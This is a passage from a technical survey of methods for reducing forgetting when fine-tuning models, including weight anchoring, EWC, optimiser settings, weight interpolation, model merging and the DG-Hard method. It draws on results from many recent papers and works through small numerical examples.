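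Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 general instruction examples and tested on 19 benchmarks of mathematics, programming and knowledge. On all seven models in their main comparison, the transferred update gave scores 0.2 to 3.7 points higher than direct tuning did. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 68.0 before tuning, 65.7 after direct tuning and 69.4 with the transferred update. Multiplying the update by slightly more than 1 improved results a little further.

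In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a separate experiment with 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests.

| Instruction-tuned model | Before tuning | Tuned directly | With update from raw model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 |

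The transferred update avoided most of the damage from direct tuning, but it still made the strongest model worse. The comparison may also overstate that damage, because every method used the same learning rate, and a lower one often prevents much of the forgetting. Ruan and colleagues improved on the transfer by weighting each word in the training answers by the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigned to it, which raised Qwen to 42.9. When they halved both the instruction-tuning change and the new update before combining them, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 10.3. This is some evidence that moving toward the raw weights can harm a chat model, though halving the new update may have contributed to the low score.

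*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about unrelated knowledge. The researchers trained models on invented documents to give them a particular belief or habit, then checked whether the models could still distinguish real things from imaginary ones that the documents never mentioned. Before this training, Qwen3-14B rated real entities as 87 percentage points more likely to be real, on average, than made-up ones. Training the instruction-tuned model directly cut this gap to 31 points, while learning the update on the raw model and transferring it to the instruction-tuned one left the gap at 70. The model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before training, 53% after direct training, and 18% with the transferred update.

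The transferred update gave this protection but instilled the intended habit less strongly. Nutter and colleagues scored how strongly each model showed the habit it was trained to have. Llama-3.3-70B scored 27 before training, 75 after direct training and only 43 with the transferred update, although it learned the new facts just as well. On Qwen3-14B the gap was smaller, at 61 after direct training and 54 with the transferred update. A further round of fine-tuning nearly closed the gap on Llama and put the transferred update slightly ahead on Qwen. They also fitted updates at several stages of another model's training, and only those learned before instruction tuning had the advantage.

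Even among raw checkpoints, the best model may not be the best reference. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) shows that, for linear models with L2-SP, the source weights with the lowest error on their own task are generally not the best to transfer from. Rofin and colleagues found that late pretraining checkpoints forget more at a given learning rate, which suggests that something similar may hold for language models.

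## How hard should the pull be, and should it be equal for all weights?

The anchor strength λ sets how far the data can move the weights from the anchor. The value of λ makes no difference in directions the data doesn't cover, but it matters in directions the data covers only weakly, which are probably far more common in real layers.

We can see its effect by giving the second input of the two-input layer a little energy, so that G is diag(4, 0.1). The base weights, which serve as the anchor, are still (1, 1), and the expert's are (3, 5).

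| λ | Calibrated weights | Distance to expert covered, first weight | Distance to expert covered, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (3.00, 4.64) | 99.8% | 91% |
| 0.1 | (2.95, 3.00) | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | (2.60, 1.36) | 80% | 9% |
| 10 | (1.57, 1.04) | 29% | 1% |

With λ = 0.1, the first weight fits the data almost perfectly, but the second moves halfway to the expert on very little evidence. With λ = 10, the second weight barely moves, but the layer loses most of the benefit of calibration. A value of 1 is a decent compromise because it lies between the two energies, 4 and 0.1.

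The λ that best separates two directions is the square root of the product of their energies. Here that is 0.63, and the weights move 86% of the distance in the first direction and 14% in the second. If the second energy were 1 instead of 0.1, the best λ would be 2, and the weights would move 67% and 33% of the distance. A single λ can therefore protect a weak direction without much restricting the directions the task needs only if the data excite the weak direction much less.

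### What *FEATCAL*'s values mean

The strength of the pull depends on how large λ is relative to the energies in G. If a layer's inputs are ten times larger, G is a hundred times larger, and the same λ is a hundred times weaker relative to the data. *FEATCAL* therefore divides each task's G by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each task's matrix then has a norm of 1, so no direction can have an energy above 1 for one task, or above 8 for eight tasks together.

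On this scale, *FEATCAL* uses λ = 0.05 for CLIP. If the inputs to a CLIP layer spread their energy evenly over its 768 directions, each task would contribute 0.036 per direction. Eight tasks would contribute 0.29, so the anchor would supply about 15% of the response. Real inputs are less even, so the anchor's share is smaller in the strongest directions and larger in most others.

The anchor strength is 0.00001 for the 3B Llama model and 3.0 for the 8B model. In the 3B model, the anchor supplies most of the response only in directions where the total energy is below 0.00001, so the data account for most of the response in nearly every direction they cover. In the 8B model, the total energy of a direction across the three tasks is at most 3, so the anchor supplies at least half of the response in every direction.

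The anchor's share is usually much higher. It falls below 90% only in directions with an energy above one third. The squared energies of all directions in a layer add up to at most 9, so at most about 80 directions can have that much energy, out of 4,096 in most of this model's layers. Those few directions may carry much of the layer's activity, so calibration can still change its outputs noticeably. But most of the calibrated 8B model is close to its anchor, the base plus 0.15 of each task vector. This makes it more plausible that the recovered instruction following came largely from shrinking the task vectors.

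*FEATCAL* also varied λ on CLIP, with task arithmetic and eight tasks. Accuracy barely changed across small positive values, and a very large λ suppressed the update. The two-input example suggests why small values gave similar accuracy. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 changes the first weight by only 0.04 but the second by 1.64. Test images from the calibrated tasks mostly activate the strong directions, so accuracy on them hardly changes, but an older ability that depends on the second weight could change a great deal.

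### Choosing λ for retention

*FEATCAL* leaves λ, like ρ, to be selected on a validation set, and the same problem arises if that set comes only from the experts' tasks. Such a set can reveal overfitting to the calibration sample, but it doesn't measure the base model's other abilities. A λ that scores a tenth of a point higher on the tasks would be selected even if it lowered scores elsewhere by ten points. Joshi and colleagues' chemistry runs had this problem with learning rates.

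A suitable test has to measure both how well the model learns the fine-tuning data and how much it forgets from pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) recorded the loss on held-out fine-tuning data and on held-out text from the pretraining corpus for about 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models with 30 to 600 million weights. They varied the learning rate and the optimiser to trace a frontier, made up of the runs that no other run beats on both losses. A developer could trace the same kind of frontier by varying λ.

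The frontier shows the possible trade-offs, but the developer still has to decide how much new-task performance to give up. In one comparison, the researchers accept a fine-tuning loss 10% above the best in exchange for less forgetting. A developer could choose λ the same way, by taking the value with the lowest pretraining loss among those whose fine-tuning loss is within 10% of the best.

Held-out pretraining text covers far more than a handful of benchmarks, but many developers release a model's weights without the pretraining data. General web text, or a set of tests unrelated to the update, can be used instead. A chat model also needs tests of whether it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, which web text barely measures. Some tests should not be used to choose λ, because a λ chosen on a test will tend to look too good on that test.

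Some abilities may be lost at any reasonable λ. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that teaches a model to stop using some of the rules it had learned. A strong enough pull toward the pretrained weights preserved the model's internal representations. But even with the strongest pull, the model still rarely used those rules, because suppressing them took only a small change in the weights and training on the new data kept favoring that change.

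### Pulling harder on the weights that matter

An equal pull takes no account of which weights the old abilities need. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, gives each weight its own strength:

penalty = λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ_base)²

Here Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It is the average of the squared derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to the weight, using inputs from the old data and outputs sampled from the model's own predictions. A weight with a typical derivative of 2 gets an importance of 4, while one with a typical derivative of 0.01 gets 0.0001, so the first is pulled 40,000 times as hard.

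Suppose the old abilities in the two-input example depend mainly on the second weight, so the importances are 0.1 and 10. With λ = 1, the calibrated weights are (2.95, 1.04). An equal pull gives the first value at λ = 0.1 and the second at λ = 10, so no single equal pull could produce both.

If the importances were swapped, the result would be (1.57, 3.00). The pull would then protect the first weight even though the new data push it strongly, whereas an equal pull protects such weights least. The model would do worse on the new task, but the pull would be protecting a weight that the old abilities use.

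*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) presents EWC as approximate Bayesian updating. The old data leave some uncertainty about each weight, which EWC approximates with a normal distribution centred on the base value. The more tightly the old data determine a weight, the narrower its distribution and the stronger the pull. Chelba and Acero's capitalizer used the same idea with one variance for every weight.

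Li and colleagues tried these importances in their image experiments and called the result L2-SP-Fisher. After fine-tuning on each of four new tasks, accuracy on the original task fell by 3.2 to 4.9 points with L2-SP-Fisher and by 3.6 to 5.3 with plain L2-SP, a difference of 0.4 to 0.6 points per task. Accuracy on the new tasks was the same with both penalties or up to 0.4 points lower with L2-SP-Fisher, and they recommended plain L2-SP. They had expected the Fisher version to do better, and suggest it didn't because their goal was accuracy on the new task rather than retention.

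The importances seem to matter more when retention is the goal. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compared them with an equal pull on every weight in three continual-learning setups, where a network learns a series of tasks and must not forget the earlier ones. The importances worked significantly better.

### What the importances cost

Unlike a plain anchor, EWC needs data that exercise the old abilities. Li and colleagues had the original images, but someone who downloads a language model usually has to find substitute data. The trainer must also store an importance value for each weight, as well as the copy of the base. These values ignore interactions between weights. Recording the interaction between every pair would take a matrix with billions of rows and columns, which *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models. The paper's method instead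 protects the dominant directions of the pretrained weight matrices, which overlap strongly with the sensitive directions and can be found without data.

Another shortcut reuses the record of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training. *Fishers for Free?* found that this record worked slightly better than the Fisher information in EWC. Using it requires no extra computation, but it's only available if whoever trained the base model saved and shared it.

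Many implementations also compute the importances crudely. A common version, the empirical Fisher, uses the dataset's correct answers instead of outputs drawn from the model. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) cites earlier theoretical and experimental evidence against this, and describes the most common method in continual learning as even cruder. Averaging the gradients of several examples before squaring them can lose information. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0, so an important weight would get no protection.

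### Tests on language models

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared equal and unequal pulls directly. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics with LoRA, pulling LoRA's small added matrices toward their starting values. They estimated the weights' importance using one batch from each of three common-sense and science tests, then measured forgetting on the same three tests.

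| Pull | λ chosen to favour | Average on old abilities | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Equal | Retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal | New task | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Fisher | Retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Fisher | New task | 63.5% | 25.3% |

When λ is set to favour the new task, the two kinds of pull perform about equally, given that GSM8K scores varied by about two points between runs. The Fisher version is better when the developer wants more retention. It recovers 4.0 points on the old abilities and loses 0.8 in mathematics, whereas the equal pull recovers 4.8 and loses 6.4. An equal pull with λ between the two settings compared here might narrow that difference, but Sliwa and colleagues found that the Fisher version generally gave the better trade-off across their whole sweep.

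Measuring forgetting on the tests that supplied the importances favours the method. In a partial check for this bias, importances estimated from either WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone were enough to reduce forgetting on all three tests. Including interactions between weights in the estimates did not improve the results. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) instead applies the penalty to the product of the two LoRA matrices, so it does not penalise changes to the matrices that cancel out in the product.

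Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to all the weights of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with two billion weights. They trained the model on Lithuanian web text and estimated each weight's importance from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Without EWC, the model's accuracy on English tests fell considerably, and it lost much of its mathematical ability, presumably because the web text contained little mathematics. With λ at 10¹², the model barely changed.

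Between these extremes, EWC preserved the English abilities and also raised accuracy on five of seven tests in Lithuanian. But the model kept its mathematical ability only with λ above about 10⁶, and its Lithuanian answers became less fluent from about 10⁹. λ has to be this large because the importances are squares of small derivatives, and a typical derivative of 0.0001 gives an importance of only 0.00000001. Someone who changes the model or the data used to calculate the importances therefore has to search for λ again. Šliogeris and colleagues tested only six values and call the best choice an open question. They also did not test an equal pull, which might have given some or all of the same benefit.

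*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that EWC reduced forgetting only by preventing much of the new learning. Choosing the new training data carefully led to less forgetting and more new learning than EWC did.

### The output weights of rare words

*A Deafening Silence*, released in October 2026, instead looks for weights that training on the new data moves without any benefit to the new task, and finds many of them in the last layer.

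That layer has one row of weights, called an output embedding, for every token the model can produce. The model multiplies the row by its current internal state h to get the token's score. Suppose the new data are Korean and the English token "bicycle" never appears. At every position, the model still gives "bicycle" some tiny probability p, and training lowers it by pushing the token's row in the direction of −p·h. Because "bicycle" is never the right answer, nothing pushes the row back. (The token's input weights don't have this problem, since they get a gradient only when the token appears in the text.)

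Such small pushes would hardly matter with plain gradient descent, but they are so consistent that Adam's rescaling turns them into nearly full-sized steps. After enough of these steps, the rows of many English tokens have drifted, and the model predicts English text worse.

To test this explanation, the researchers froze one group of weights at a time while they trained models on Korean. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code. In five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the main body of the network removed only 0.4% to 12% of the forgetting. Learning depended on other weights in the body, and freezing those reduced it by 9% to 41%.

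The remedy is to raise Adam's small constant ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 in the output layer only. This multiplies each step by s/(s + ε), where s is the typical gradient size. A rare token's weight with s = 0.00000005 keeps about 1/2000 of its step, while a weight with s = 0.00005 keeps 1/3.

The reduction in forgetting mentioned earlier, 39.4% to 67.9%, comes from seven models with 0.4 to 12 billion weights, none of which learned less Korean. The range excludes the smallest model, whose training collapsed at its best learning rate, and relies on at most three runs per model. With six runs, one model's reduction fell from 43.8% to 32.7%, and it learned 7% less than without the remedy, because two of the runs went badly. The benefit is not limited to the loss on old text. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ordinary training lowered a 6.9-billion-weight model's score on five ability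 tests by 3.2 points, while training with a higher ε lowered it by 0.5.

The same study tested an equal pull toward the base. These results are for Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean:

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pull, λ = 10 | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Equal pull, λ = 30 | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Equal pull, λ = 100 | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| Freezing the output weights of rare tokens | 70.7% | −1.4% |
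| Higher ε in the output layer | 69.5% | +0.4% |

Freezing a weight amounts to an infinitely strong pull toward its base value. The method in the fourth row is therefore an extremely unequal anchor, since it freezes some weights and leaves the rest free. It removed more forgetting than the strongest equal pull and gave up less than a tenth as much to do so. It also needed no old data, because the researchers chose the rows of weights by finding which tokens appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the Korean text.

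Adam makes an equal pull less selective than the formula for a single layer suggests. Suppose the trainer applies the pull separately from Adam's update, moving each weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to the base at every step, where η is the learning rate. A weight with a steady gradient moves away by about η per step, so the two movements balance at a distance of 1/λ from the base, however small the gradient is. In the two-input example with λ = 1, both weights would stop near (2, 2), whereas the formula gives (2.60, 1.36). A rare token's row can drift as far as a weight the new task needs.

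The study left out EWC because estimating how important each weight is requires the original data. Sliwa and colleagues' results suggest that a few batches of substitute text might be enough, so including EWC in a comparison on Korean would be worthwhile.

The remedy also depends on the new data. A developer can estimate the risk before training by measuring what share of the tokens in old text are rare in the new data. For the Pythia models, the share was 63% with Korean, 56% with code and 34% with mathematics, and they forgot most after training on Korean and least after mathematics. When the researchers fine-tuned three models on English instructions, which use mostly familiar words, raising ε in the output layer reduced forgetting by only 6% to 15%. Most of the forgetting came from the body of the network, where the same weights hold old abilities and new learning. Raising ε there reduced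 forgetting by about a third in the two models they tested, but one of them learned 6.7% less.

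## Can lost abilities be recovered by mixing the base weights back in?

Penalties, distance limits and optimiser settings have to be in place before training starts. Interpolation also works on a model that has already forgotten. It needs only the base and fine-tuned weights, and takes a weighted average of the two:

W_mix = (1 − c)W_base + cW_fine-tuned

Here c is the fine-tuned model's share of the mix, so c = 0 gives the base model and c = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. This is the same as task arithmetic with a single task vector scaled by c.

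Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularized the idea in 2022 with WiSE-FT, a method for image models such as CLIP. Fine-tuning can make these models better at one kind of picture but worse at others, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones can restore some of the lost ability. An even mix (c = 0.5) has become a common default.

### Why an average can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, a and b, outputs a × b × x for an input x. With weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), it outputs x, but with their average, (0, 0), it outputs zero for every input.

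A fine-tuned model often avoids this problem because its training started at the base weights and may not have moved far from them. Researchers call two sets of weights linearly connected if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. Any mix of the two is then a working model.

A simple calculation shows why a mix can keep most of both models' abilities. Suppose that both losses are quadratic along the line, and that the fine-tuned model sits at the lowest point for the new task and the base model at the lowest point for the old abilities. Then

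share of the new task's improvement kept = 1 − (1 − c)²

share of the damage to old abilities undone = 1 − c²

At c = 0.5, the mixed model keeps half of the weight change and 75% of the improvement on the new task, and it recovers 75% of the loss in old abilities. The second half of the weight change improves the new task only a little, because the new-task loss is nearly flat there, but it does most of the damage to the old abilities.

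### How it differs from a penalty

Interpolation uses no data, so unlike a penalty it moves the weights the same fraction of the way back in every direction.

The table shows the downside of this for the two-input layer, which has one strongly excited direction (g = 4) and one weakly excited direction (g = 0.1). It lists squared errors for the new task and for two old abilities, each of which depends on a different direction.

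| Model | Weights | New task: input (2, 0), target 6 | Old ability: input (0, 1), target 1 | Old ability: input (1, 0), target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1) | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | (3, 5) | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Even mix | (2, 3) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | (2.6, 1.36) | 0.64 | 0.13 | 2.56 |

The penalty beats the even mix on the new task and on the old ability that uses the weak direction, but the mix does better on the old ability that shares a direction with the new task. Language models probably have many abilities of this last kind, so the penalty's advantage is less clear than it first looks.

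Interpolation also takes much less compute to tune. Trying another λ usually means training again, whereas trying another c takes one pass over the weights and a round of tests.

### Where mixing has worked

In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model to match pictures of 200 kinds of bird to their names. They then mixed it with the pretrained model and also tested it on 348 kinds of bird not in the training set.

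| Share of fine-tuned weights | Birds in the training set | Other birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| 25% | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| 75% | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| 100% (fine-tuned) | 91.1% | 71.6% |

The even mix recovered 94% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had lost on the other birds, and it did slightly better than the fine-tuned model on the birds in the training set. This is better than the quadratic calculation would suggest. On a harder test, where the labels described a bird's features without naming it, the even mix scored 15.1% on the other birds, compared with 13.9% for the pretrained model and 13.7% for the fine-tuned one.

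The result comes from a single training run, and the task was easy for interpolation. The pretrained model already recognised 88.8% of the target birds, so fine-tuning had added little accuracy that mixing the base weights back in could remove.

The model may also have kept most of its knowledge of the other birds. In another run, which trained on descriptions as well as names, Onda and colleagues ignored the labels and compared each picture with the average of other pictures of the same kind. By this measure, accuracy on the other birds fell only from 90.9% to 88.4% during fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned model matched just 70.8% of these pictures to the right name. Fine-tuning seems to have disturbed the link between pictures and names more than the ability to tell the birds apart.

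The same approach has been tried in language models, with the pretrained weights as the base and instruction tuning as the update. Hu and colleagues mixed the pretrained weights back into instruction-tuned models to try to reverse the overconfidence that the tuning causes. Most of their results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but linear averaging showed the same pattern.

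For Llama-3.1-8B, a mix of 90% instruction-tuned and 10% base weights scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 46.5% for the base model and 50.7% for the instruction-tuned one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.198 in the instruction-tuned model to 0.074 in the mix. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a mix with 70% instruction-tuned weights scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruction-tuned one, and the gap fell from 0.320 to 0.065.

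The gains in accuracy on these two tests are small, and the best share differed between them, so picking the best of several mixes may explain part of the gains. The drop in overconfidence is far too large to be explained this way. Accuracy rose more clearly in larger models. The best mixes of the 12- and 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 models scored more than four points higher on MMLU-Pro than the instruction-tuned versions, and a share of about one half worked well for both sizes.

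As the share of base weights grew, the models lost some of the behaviour that instruction tuning is meant to add. They followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. No mix was less safe than the base model, but a chat model should be safer than that.

When the base is the instruction-tuned model, mixing has the opposite effect on safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 that refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned each separately on reasoning, medical conversations, programming and software tool use. Although none of this data was harmful, every fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests more often than before.

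Mixing the original weights back in often brought compliance close to its original level, while performance on the new task stayed the same or improved. Farn and colleagues chose the mix based only on performance on the new task, so they needed no safety data. Mixing also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama 3 had lost during fine-tuning.

They also tried weight decay, which helped only slightly compared with mixing. Because they fine-tuned with LoRA, weight decay should have pulled the model toward its original weights, so this is close to a comparison between mixing and an anchoring penalty. It isn't decisive, because weight decay at its usual strengths pulls very weakly. The safety tests were also fairly gentle, since they used direct harmful requests without any of the tricks people use to get around refusals.

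### Retention in merged models

A model merged from several experts is already a kind of mix with the base, because the scale on the task vectors sets how far the merged weights are from the base weights. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the base model's knowledge. It used eight base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, four of them only pretrained and four also instruction-tuned. From each, the researchers trained five experts, in instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, programming and safety, and combined them with eight merging methods.

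Retention is the merged model's score divided by the base model's, so a model that scored 45 where its base scored 50 would have a retention of 0.9. It was measured on six tests on which the base models do well, covering general knowledge, trivia, reading comprehension, conversational questions, biomedical questions and French-to-English translation. The tests overlap somewhat with the experts' training, since one expert learned from multilingual data and two of the six tests involve translation or general knowledge that the multilingual tests also cover.

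Merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge than models trained on all five subjects at once, but did worse on the subjects themselves. Among the merging methods, smaller scales led to less forgetting. Task arithmetic typically needed a larger scale than a plain average to do well on the five subjects, and it led to more forgetting.

He and colleagues did not mix the base weights back into the jointly trained models. Doing so would make the comparison fairer, since they attribute the merged models' advantage to staying near the base. A jointly trained model at c = 0.5 might retain as much as the merged models do.

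Sparse task vectors also reduced forgetting. TIES, for example, keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero, so the corresponding weights return to their base values unless another expert's task vector changes them. Localize-and-Stitch learns a small set of weights to keep from each expert and leaves the rest at their base values.

DARE also makes the task vectors sparse but preserved less of the base model's knowledge. It drops entries at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average change the same. He et al. attribute the weaker retention to the random dropping, and a short calculation suggests why. If fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.01 and p is 0.9, DARE changes it by 0.1 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise leaves it at its base value. The expected squared change is then 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times the original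 0.0001. DARE therefore increases the distance from the base unless a smaller scale compensates, whereas keeping only the largest entries reduces it.

### Where mixing has failed

Interpolation has also made models worse. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tried it on three models with seven billion weights each. They mixed Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, with the base Qwen2.5 model. They mixed two reasoning models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5.

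They measured forgetting question by question. If 15% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points, but the model has forgotten 15% of the answers. Some of these changes are lucky guesses that later went wrong, so Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of them. With k answer options, it is

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

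With four options and accuracies of 80% and 70%, this gives 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2% of the questions.

The main results compare each mix with the post-trained model (the coder or the reasoning model). A mix "forgets" if it loses anything the post-trained model could do, including newly learned abilities. Recovered base knowledge appears in a separate count of questions that the post-trained model got wrong and the mix gets right.

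For Qwen2.5-Coder, mixing in even a small share of the base weights caused moderate forgetting and recovered little. The damage was severe for OpenThinker3, whose mixes often repeated words or phrases and typically never gave a final answer. OpenThinker did better, with small overall gains but moderate forgetting. Some of that forgetting may be noise, because the models generated text partly at random and could answer the same question differently on another try.

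If a mix loses some of the post-trained model's abilities, it may have moved back toward the base. Harmon and colleagues therefore also compared each mix with its base. Mixes of the coder showed moderate to large forgetting relative to the raw model too, and mixes of OpenThinker3 showed large forgetting relative to the instruction-tuned model. Both models in the OpenThinker3 mixes write coherent text, so the garbled output suggests that the straight line between their weights crosses a region of high loss, where no choice of c would give a good model.

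Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures: they merged only two checkpoints, while other work often merges eight or more, and their checkpoints may lie further apart than is usual in merging research. The number of checkpoints is probably not the main problem, since the successful mixes of bird classifiers and of chat models also combined only two models. Weight drift is a more plausible cause, because the loss can rise more along a longer path, but Harmon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

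Mixing failed in a different way for Verma and colleagues' product-recommendation model. They mixed the original and final weights in a range of proportions, then compared each mix's text scores with the original model's and its recommendations with the fine-tuned model's. No proportion gave good results on both text and recommendations. They think the averaging came too late, after the rapid forgetting early in fine-tuning.

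However, early forgetting alone cannot be the reason, because a mix depends only on the two sets of weights, and the original weights still have all of the text ability no matter when the fine-tuned model lost it. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) also show that a mix can reverse an almost total loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, which raised its medical score from 63.1% to 75.3% but cut its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 93.0% to 1.1%. An even mix with the base scored 85.9% on GSM8K and 75.4% on the medical questions. The fine-tuned model had probably kept much of its arithmetic ability but stopped using it when asked.

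The recommendation task differs in other ways that may matter more. Verma and colleagues trained the model they tried to repair at a peak learning rate twenty times the rate they used with ORBIT, their method of averaging during training. Such large steps could easily have moved the weights out of the region where the loss stays low along the line back to the base weights. Mixing the base weights into a model trained at the lower rate would test this.

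The base model also had no ability to recommend products, because it had never seen the product IDs. The bird classifier and the medical model started out fairly good at their new tasks, so their mixes needed only part of what fine-tuning had added. A one-time average, unlike ORBIT's repeated averages, is not followed by more training that could repair the new ability.

An even mix can also recover too little on a less unusual task. Kleiman and colleagues averaged the weights once, after training Pythia on law, and recovered little of its mathematical ability.

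### Keeping only the strongest changes

A more selective method might undo only the harmful part of an update. Abro and Tahir designed DG-Hard to do this without any data, using only the base and fine-tuned weights. They assume that fine-tuning makes a few strong, organised changes to each weight matrix that serve the new task, along with many weak, random-looking changes that build up over thousands of training steps and damage other abilities.

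To separate them, DG-Hard applies a singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix. This splits the change into a sum of components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. If a square matrix with n rows contains only random noise of typical size σ, its largest singular value is about 2σ√n. DG-Hard removes every component whose singular value is below 2.31σ√n, a slightly higher cut-off that statisticians had derived as the best for recovering a simple matrix from noise.

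DG-Hard estimates σ from the median singular value, so for a square matrix the cut-off is 2.86 times the median. If the median is 1, the method keeps a component with a singular value of 5 whole and removes one with a singular value of 2. An even mix with the base weights would halve both, to 2.5 and 1. DG-Hard restores the base weights in some directions and keeps the full update in others, roughly as a penalty does. But it selects directions by how much fine-tuning changed them, whereas a penalty selects them by how strongly the data excite them.

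Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B separately on seven tasks and tested each resulting model on nine benchmarks other than its training task. Fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least three points and raised 55 by at least three. The table compares DG-Hard with an even mix of the base and fine-tuned weights and with two other methods. One penalizes the absolute change to each weight during training. The other, FAPM, resets 90% of the weights to their base values after training, choosing them by how much they changed, both absolutely and relative to their original size.

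| Method | Lost points recovered | Gains on other tests kept | Accuracy on new task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Penalty on absolute change | 79.3% | 38.7% | 98.6% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

DG-Hard reaches 83.3 on a combined score that also counts whether unaffected tests stay unaffected, compared with 76.4 for the even mix. Most of that lead comes from keeping accidental gains from fine-tuning. For instance, training on medical questions raised Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 50.6% to 87.8%, perhaps mainly because the model became better at answering multiple-choice questions. Developers might welcome such gains, but they are not abilities of the base model.

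The two methods recover the base model's abilities about equally well. Their 4.6-point difference is within the reported margins of error, and the even mix did slightly better in the few cases where fine-tuning had lowered scores by more than 20 points. In the case where Qwen's mathematics performance had collapsed, DG-Hard reached 81.6% on GSM8K, a little below the mix. With the penalty, Qwen scored 94.0% on GSM8K and kept nearly all of the medical gain, but its score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell from 86.4% to 63.7%.

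Abro and Tahir scored each fine-tuned model on the balance between its new task and the other tests. On Qwen, DG-Hard won six of the seven tasks and tied on the other. On Llama, the even mix won four, DG-Hard won one and two were ties. They trained each model only once per task. They also tried only one proportion for the mix, and a larger share of fine-tuned weights might have kept more of the accidental gains.

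DG-Hard often restored refusals as well. Fine-tuning Qwen on Winogrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution, lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 96.0% to 81.0%, and DG-Hard brought it back to 94.5%. For Llama on the same task, the rate fell from 88.0% to 75.5% and recovered to 84.0%. But the medical training raised Qwen's refusal rate from 95.0% to 99.5%, and DG-Hard then lowered it to 91.5%, below both models it started from.

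That case suggests that the weak components contain more than noise. Removing them can produce behaviour that neither parent has, just as averaging can. Abro and Tahir also acknowledge that DG-Hard would discard a useful change if fine-tuning had spread it thinly over many components. Long training on a large new body of text or code may produce such changes, and Abro and Tahir did not try the method on models such as Qwen2.5-Coder or OpenThinker3, where plain averaging failed.

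## Is distance between weights the right thing to limit?

Penalties, distance limits and mixing all keep a model's weights near their base values, but users only see its outputs. Two weight changes of the same size can affect those outputs very differently.

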